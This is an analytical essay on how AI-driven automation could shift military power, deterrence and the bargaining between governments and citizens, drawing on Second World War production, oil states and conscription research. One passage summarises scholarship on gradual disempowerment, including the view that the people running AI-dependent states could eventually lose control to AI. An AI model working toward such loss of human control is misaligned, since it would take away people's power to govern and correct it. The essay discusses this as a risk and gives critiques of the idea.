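In 1940 the United States made a quarter as many munitions as Germany, and by 1942 it made more than twice as many. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and aircraft. The change was disorderly. By mid-1942 the government had signed war contracts worth more than the whole national product of 1941, and its agencies were competing with one another for materials. The government took 18 months to sort out who controlled what.

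New plants took longer. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in April 1941. It completed its first bomber there in September 1942 and reached its peak rate of about one an hour only in 1944.

A large economy could make up for devoting a smaller share of its income to war. In 1944 Japan devoted 76% of its national income to the war and the United States 42%, but Harrison's GDP figures imply that the American war effort was still more than four times as large. The German and Soviet economies were closer in size, so the share devoted to war mattered more on the eastern front. In 1942 the Soviet economy was about a third smaller than Germany's, yet it produced nearly four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns. It had moved 44% of its national product from civilian to military use in two years.

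That result is hard to reconcile with Beckley's measure, by which Germany was about 2.5 times as strong as the Soviet Union in 1938. Allied aid and fighting on other fronts explain some of the discrepancy. Harrison also credits Soviet preparation. Before the war, the government had spread defence orders throughout civilian industry, so workers at many factories already knew how to make weapons when the factories had to convert to war production.

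The German occupation of Europe fits Beckley's argument better. Germany extracted 30–40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe. France alone supplied as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory, though Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to get food. A poor population consumes most of what it produces, which leaves little for anyone to take.

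### When workers ran short

By 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million people in uniform, a number probably equal to over a third of their prewar population of working-age men. Each new soldier left one fewer person to make weapons, mine coal or grow food.

This affected the United States least. It entered the war with millions of unemployed, and its real GDP grew 72% from 1940 to 1945 according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*, though Harrison's figures imply 56%. Household consumption rose during the war. The government never had to direct people into industrial jobs, and the head of its War Production Board described the shortages of workers as local. Even so, the army limited itself to about 90 divisions, partly because industry needed the men. Planners in 1941 had thought it would need more than 200.

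Britain had much less slack. It conscripted women from December 1941, and by mid-1944 about 55% of its workforce was in the armed forces or war industry. Its munitions output stopped growing after 1943. Germany brought in more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners, most of them by force, while rivalry between Nazi leaders left some factories and many German women outside the war effort.

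The Soviet Union came closest to breaking down. At the end of 1941 it was making far more weapons than before, but it was running out of steel, coal, electricity and food for its workers. In 1942 the government had to move labour and materials back into producing these goods to keep arms production going. Adding workers to the arms factories would not have been enough without also adding them to almost every other part of the economy.

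### What automated labour would change

Suppose a country at war has 100 people, of whom 40 do essential civilian work, 40 make arms and 20 fight. If machines took over half the civilian work and half the arms production, that would free 40 people. The country could then triple its army without making fewer weapons, or it could keep the army the same size and continue adding machines to its arms factories, as long as it had the materials.

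Factories could also convert to military production faster. Ford had to recruit and train tens of thousands of people for Willow Run. With capable robots, engineers could teach one robot a task and copy the software to the others overnight, though the factory would still need different tools and parts.

Populous countries may gain more from automation than Beckley's measure implies. Doubling a country's output without adding people doubles both GDP and GDP per head, so its score quadruples whether it is rich or poor. But in the table above, if output doubled in both countries and each person still used 8, country A's surplus would rise sixfold, from 200 to 1,200, while B's would rise from 640 to 1,440. A's surplus would grow from less than a third of B's to five-sixths. Low wages may delay automation in a country like A, unless its government pays for the machines.

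Machines may also replace soldiers. A country with an ageing population could then keep large forces, and its government could fight without having to justify many deaths or worry much that troops would refuse orders. Its threats would become more believable because fewer of its soldiers would die carrying them out.

Ukraine has gone furthest in using machines in place of soldiers, out of necessity. Its officials have attributed most Russian battlefield losses to drones, and in December 2024 one of its brigades attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones. But people controlled those machines remotely, and others had to repair and supply them. Ukraine also still needed infantry to hold ground. In 2024 it lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25, even though it was already making huge numbers of drones. So far, drones have let soldiers do more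 damage but have not ended the shortage of soldiers.

Faster research could matter as much as faster production. In 1941 German troops faced Soviet tanks that were better than their own. By 1943 new German models were superior, and Soviet designers had to respond. A country whose AI shortened each round of design from two years to six months could stay ahead, provided its factories could switch to each new design. The gain would be smaller for weapons that need long physical tests, such as missiles and submarines. It could be largest in hacking, because AI can test an attack on a copy of the target's software within minutes.

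### Drones, ships and shells

Small drones are the easiest major weapon to make in large numbers. Ukraine produced about two million in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy some 4.5 million in 2025, although its economy is less than a hundredth the size of America's. In November 2025 the US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and hoped to buy at least a million within two or three years. The United States could afford more drones than Ukraine, but it had been spending its money on other weapons and lacked factories for cheap motors, batteries and cameras.

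China has the factories to make drones in large numbers. One Chinese company, DJI, sells roughly 70% of the world's commercial drones, and Ukrainian drone manufacturers have relied heavily on Chinese parts. Ukraine's drone output is therefore a poor measure of what it could make alone.

The gap in shipbuilding is wider. Chinese yards built more than half of the world's merchant tonnage in 2024, and American yards built about 0.1%. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, one Chinese state company built more commercial tonnage that year than the whole American industry had built since the Second World War. The United States still has better submarines and more aircraft carriers, but in a long war China could convert its commercial shipyards to build warships, as America converted its car factories to military production in 1942.

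American shipyards are slow partly because they are short of workers. They have been delivering about 1.2 attack submarines a year, while the navy wants two. The navy has estimated that the industry must hire some 140,000 people over a decade. In December 2025 it announced a $448 million programme to bring AI into shipbuilding. It said that in a trial at one submarine builder, software cut a scheduling job from 160 hours to under ten minutes. This saves a lot of planning time, but people still have to weld the hull. Robots that could weld in cramped spaces would help the United States more than better scheduling would, although they would also help China.

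Artillery shells show how long it can take to expand production of even a simple weapon. The United States made about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and about 40,000 a month in 2025, far below its target of 100,000. It had stopped making TNT in 1986, and it doesn't expect a new TNT plant in Kentucky to open until 2028. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about three million shells a year, compared with 1.2 million for the United States and Europe together, whose combined economies are many times larger than Russia's. Kennedy's thesis is about change over decades, but a war can end before the richer side has built the factories it needs.

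More machine workers would not have produced TNT without a plant, and they would not have produced the plant without permits, equipment and chemicals. Materials could also directly limit a robot army, which would need many rare-earth magnets. A country gets the quickest military benefit from automated labour if it has already built the factories and stocked the materials.

### What nuclear weapons prevent

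However many drones a country has, it can't safely invade one that could respond by destroying its cities with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI able to match people at most tasks would not change this. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection whose contributors disagree about many of the dangers of such AI.

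To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once or shoot down those that survived. It couldn't rehearse either operation under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon's argument is strong because even a small failure would be catastrophic. If an attack destroyed 99% of 300 warheads, the remaining three could kill millions of people.

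Nuclear deterrence does much less to stop pressure short of invasion than to stop invasion itself. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, yet they armed opposite sides in wars from Vietnam to Afghanistan. A nuclear-armed country can still be blockaded, or lose a conventional fight over a distant island, if neither side thinks the dispute is worth a nuclear war. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Automated arms production would therefore give its owner the most leverage over countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally.

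Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That would weaken the link between output and power, since a group with almost no industry could threaten a rich state.

### Why rivals might act before a lead matures

A country that expects to fall behind may prefer a conflict now to one it would probably lose later. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting. One of them has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 35 to it on average. If its rival's machines will cut that chance to 20% in five years, fighting then will be worth only 5, and the rival will be able to impose almost any settlement. The rival could promise to be generous, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

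By late 1941, the United States had cut off oil exports to Japan and was building a fleet that Japan could never match. Japan's leaders chose to attack before the new ships were ready. They did not expect their enemies to mobilise so vigorously, as Harrison notes, and the attack helped cause that mobilisation.

Nuclear weapons make open war much less attractive. If each side loses 100 by fighting instead of 15, fighting now is worth −50 to the weaker country, so it does better by conceding. But it could still try to slow its rival down with a cyberattack on a data centre or covert damage to a power supply, especially if it could deny responsibility. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game where both would grow fastest by cooperating. But each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the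 rival does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable.

The danger depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack because it feared its rival would soon be able to disarm it in a first strike, even if no such strike was possible. Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and she suggests that faster, more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also requires rivals to reveal capabilities that competition gives them reasons to hide.

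Mueller describes three ways for a leading country to discourage an early attack. It can protect its data centres well enough that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival a share of the technology. Threatening retaliation does little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. Sharing the technology gives the rival less to fear but reduces the leader's advantage. In Root's model, the two sides have more reason to cooperate if they also fear losing control of AI themselves, or seeing it spread to others who would misuse it.

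## What changes when a government needs fewer workers and soldiers

A government that threatens a rival, or refuses a rival's demand, usually has to ask its own people to accept some hardship, such as higher prices, lost export jobs or having to fight. If machines generated most of its income and did most of its fighting, the government would have less reason to care whether people agreed. But the same machines could put voters out of work and turn them against AI.

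### What rulers needed from their people

Rulers have often had to bargain for money. Charles I governed England without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he recalled it because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. The political scientist Margaret Levi has argued that even strong governments can't collect taxes by force alone, so they depend on people who pay more or less willingly.

Mass armies also gave ordinary men bargaining power. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because armies mostly lived off the land they crossed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and some governments could eventually put a tenth of their population in uniform. According to a paper by Alberto Alesina and two co-authors,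 elites provided public services and took less for themselves to make people accept conscription (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017).

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether conscription also led to wider voting rights. In countries where some men still couldn't vote, it found 47 occasions since 1817 when a government extended the vote to men of more social classes.

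| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

*Estimated chance that a government extended the vote to more men in a given year.*

If these chances stayed the same through a four-year war, a country with conscription would have a 40% chance of extending the vote, and a country without it would have a 6% chance. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and abolished the property requirement for male voters in 1918.

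But governments gave citizens only limited political power in return for military service. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made no difference to whether a country became a democracy or whether its army staged a coup. Germany let all men over 25 vote from 1871, but its chancellor answered to the emperor rather than parliament.

Other scholars think the poor won the vote mainly by threatening revolt. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, concluded from worldwide data that the poor "fought their way into the representative institutions". Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found robust evidence that the threat of revolt led to wider voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war mattered too. If they are right, a government that no longer needed workers or soldiers would still have to fear revolt, unless machines could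 also control crowds.

*Democracy and International Conflict* offers a third explanation, in which elites extended the vote to make their country a tougher opponent, which increased its leverage. Poorer citizens would vote for more weapons than the rich would, because they paid only a small share of the taxes that bought them.

Mass armies have since shrunk, partly because precise long-range weapons made them less useful, which provides a test of the argument. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and neither took the vote away from anyone. But other concessions didn't last as well. Economists and political scientists have found that governments raised taxes on the rich most during the two world wars, to compensate the people who fought. America's top income tax rate was 94% in 1944 and is 37% today. Other factors also pushed the rate down,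 and governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers throughout.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

AI could reduce those remaining needs too. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that when governments and companies earn their money from AI, they will lose their incentive to invest in people. A government now pays for schools and courts partly because productive workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a new power station might raise more revenue than a new school. People without jobs also couldn't strike, so they would find it harder to pressure the government into funding schools.

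*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a broader process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden AI takeover. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't work unless people take part. For example, a government can't treat its people too harshly if its police and soldiers come from the same families and may refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that limit. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and enforce laws that few voters could understand.

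International rivalry could push even reluctant governments into this, since a country that kept people in charge of its army and administration might fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group to gain the power that others lose. Kulveit and colleagues think that even this group could eventually lose control to AI, in which case it would no longer make sense to ask which country had the leverage.

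Both arguments depend on AI replacing people in nearly everything, which it is far from doing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology will advance without interruption. The objection is fair, because a country whose economy and politics were breaking down might be unable to keep building data centres.

Governments may also provide services for reasons that have little to do with needing workers. Agustina Paglayan has found that they often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach children obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite her research, but they give public education as an example of something states provided because they depended on their citizens. A state that no longer needed its citizens' labour might still keep schools open to teach obedience, though this would hardly give people more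 power.

### What oil did to governments

Some governments already rely mainly on income that their citizens didn't produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them export oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. It found at least some support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy loyalty, it pays for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

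Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries might be authoritarian for other reasons, such as a long history of weak institutions. Using data going back to 1800, they found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data to show that the effect appeared late. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as the oil-rich ones.

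This reply is strong because it explains the timing as well as the difference. Some scholars still attribute the pattern to events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that a general curse exists, but they agree with Ross's (2015) review that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

Oil seems to change politics much less in countries that are already democracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that sudden resource income had no effect on their political systems. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that oil hadn't transformed politics in Guyana, a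 much more recent producer, as the theory predicts. Venezuela is a counterexample. It had elected governments from 1958, but Hugo Chávez later used oil money to entrench himself.

Autocrats have also differed widely in how they spend oil money. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 a head. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per 1,000. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine cite, think rulers share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did during a long rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. Given Oman's fall in child deaths, *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, is wrong to list it among countries whose people mostly live in abject poverty.

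Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace. It also has to prepare for the day when the oil runs out, whereas AI won't run out. AI could also help rulers detect and crush the kind of revolt that led Oman's government to spend more on its people.

Oil affected politics only after governments captured the income, and governments don't yet collect much from AI developers. All corporate taxes together provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Companies can also move AI profits abroad more easily than oil production. *Position* recommends that governments adopt a token tax before they lose interest in their citizens, but the tax itself would make them more dependent on AI revenue. Norway's experience suggests that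 this dependence matters less than whether voters already control how the government spends the money.

The history of oil-rich countries therefore gives more reason to expect AI to entrench China's government than to end American democracy. Countries that rent foreign AI, by contrast, could lose taxes on wages without gaining much income from the machines.

### Bearing more cost abroad

A government that can ignore its people's losses is harder to coerce. Suppose refusing a foreign demand would cause losses of 10 to a country's citizens and 2 to the government's budget. A government that needs public support has to count both losses, so it might make concessions worth up to 12 to avoid them. One that lives on AI revenue might count only the 2. This improves the government's outside option, although its people would suffer just as much.

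Iraq after 1990 was an extreme case. International sanctions blocked most of its oil exports for years and impoverished much of the population, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003. Without most of his oil income, he relied on repression and control of food rations.

The same freedom could make a government more willing to start disputes. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that oil states have been especially aggressive under revolutionary leaders, such as Iraq's Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. Saudi Arabia had more oil than either country but usually behaved more cautiously. Oil income seems to have let leaders take risks they already wanted to take, and AI income might do the same.

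Using fewer soldiers would also remove a restraint on going to war. In a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, Americans were less willing to support a war if it involved a draft. They might object even less to a war fought mainly by machines.

A government's threats can also become less credible when it no longer has to answer to public opinion. James Fearon argued in 1994 that foreigners are more likely to believe a leader's threats if voters would punish the leader for backing down. Historians have found few clear cases of this, so the disadvantage is probably small compared with the advantage of being able to ignore the cost of a long dispute.

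### When displaced workers resist

A government may lose its old income well before AI provides a new one. In 2024, personal income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. If a firm saves $30,000 by replacing a clerk paid $40,000 with AI, the government might lose $12,000 in taxes on the clerk's pay. At the 21% corporate rate, it would collect only $6,300 of the firm's extra profit, and it might also have to support the clerk. It would need to tax the extra profit at 40% to replace the lost revenue. A government short of money has less to spend on arms or foreign aid, even if its economy is growing.

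Recent job losses in US office work may be an early sign of displacement. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

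The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began a few months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could do little office work unaided. Companies were also facing higher interest rates and had hired heavily after the pandemic. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which may delay a political reaction because graduates who each fail to find a job are harder to organise than workers whose factory has closed.

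Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. The month before, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in Reason magazine, the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Congress hasn't passed it, and Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

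If the United States alone paused development, Chinese companies could use the time to close a gap that is only months long for most work. America would then lose some of the leverage it gets from having the best models, though it would keep its larger stock of chips. It would lose less of its lead by sharing the gains more widely through a tax or benefit, if that was enough to satisfy voters.

Anger at machines has changed politics before. In 1830 English farm labourers began destroying the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work, in what became known as the Swing riots. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more unrest where farmers had adopted more of the machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that voters who lived near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Displaced workers thus frightened people with power into political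 reform, but most of the workers gained little from it. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 mainly to middle-class men, and the government transported hundreds of rioters to Australia.

### Jobs and AI in China

China's government doesn't face national elections, but it has good reason to fear unemployment. In August 2025, unemployment among 16-to-24-year-olds, excluding students, was 18.9%. That month the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In the plan, the government also tells officials to assess the risks to employment and to favour uses of AI that create jobs.

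Chinese labour law also protects some workers. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk on to its employee. They also said it should first have tried to retrain him or find him another post.

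This fits Eibl and Hertog's finding that autocrats look after people who could threaten them. It also suggests that China's government doesn't yet think it can rule without popular consent, despite its extensive surveillance. American employers can usually dismiss workers whose jobs they automate, so American workers who want similar protection need a new law or a union contract.

Protecting jobs reduces what a company saves by automating, because the company has to pay for both the AI and the worker. If China widely enforced rulings that protect jobs, it could fall behind in replacing workers with AI even if its models were as good as America's. But its workforce is shrinking, and employers can also automate a job when the person doing it retires.
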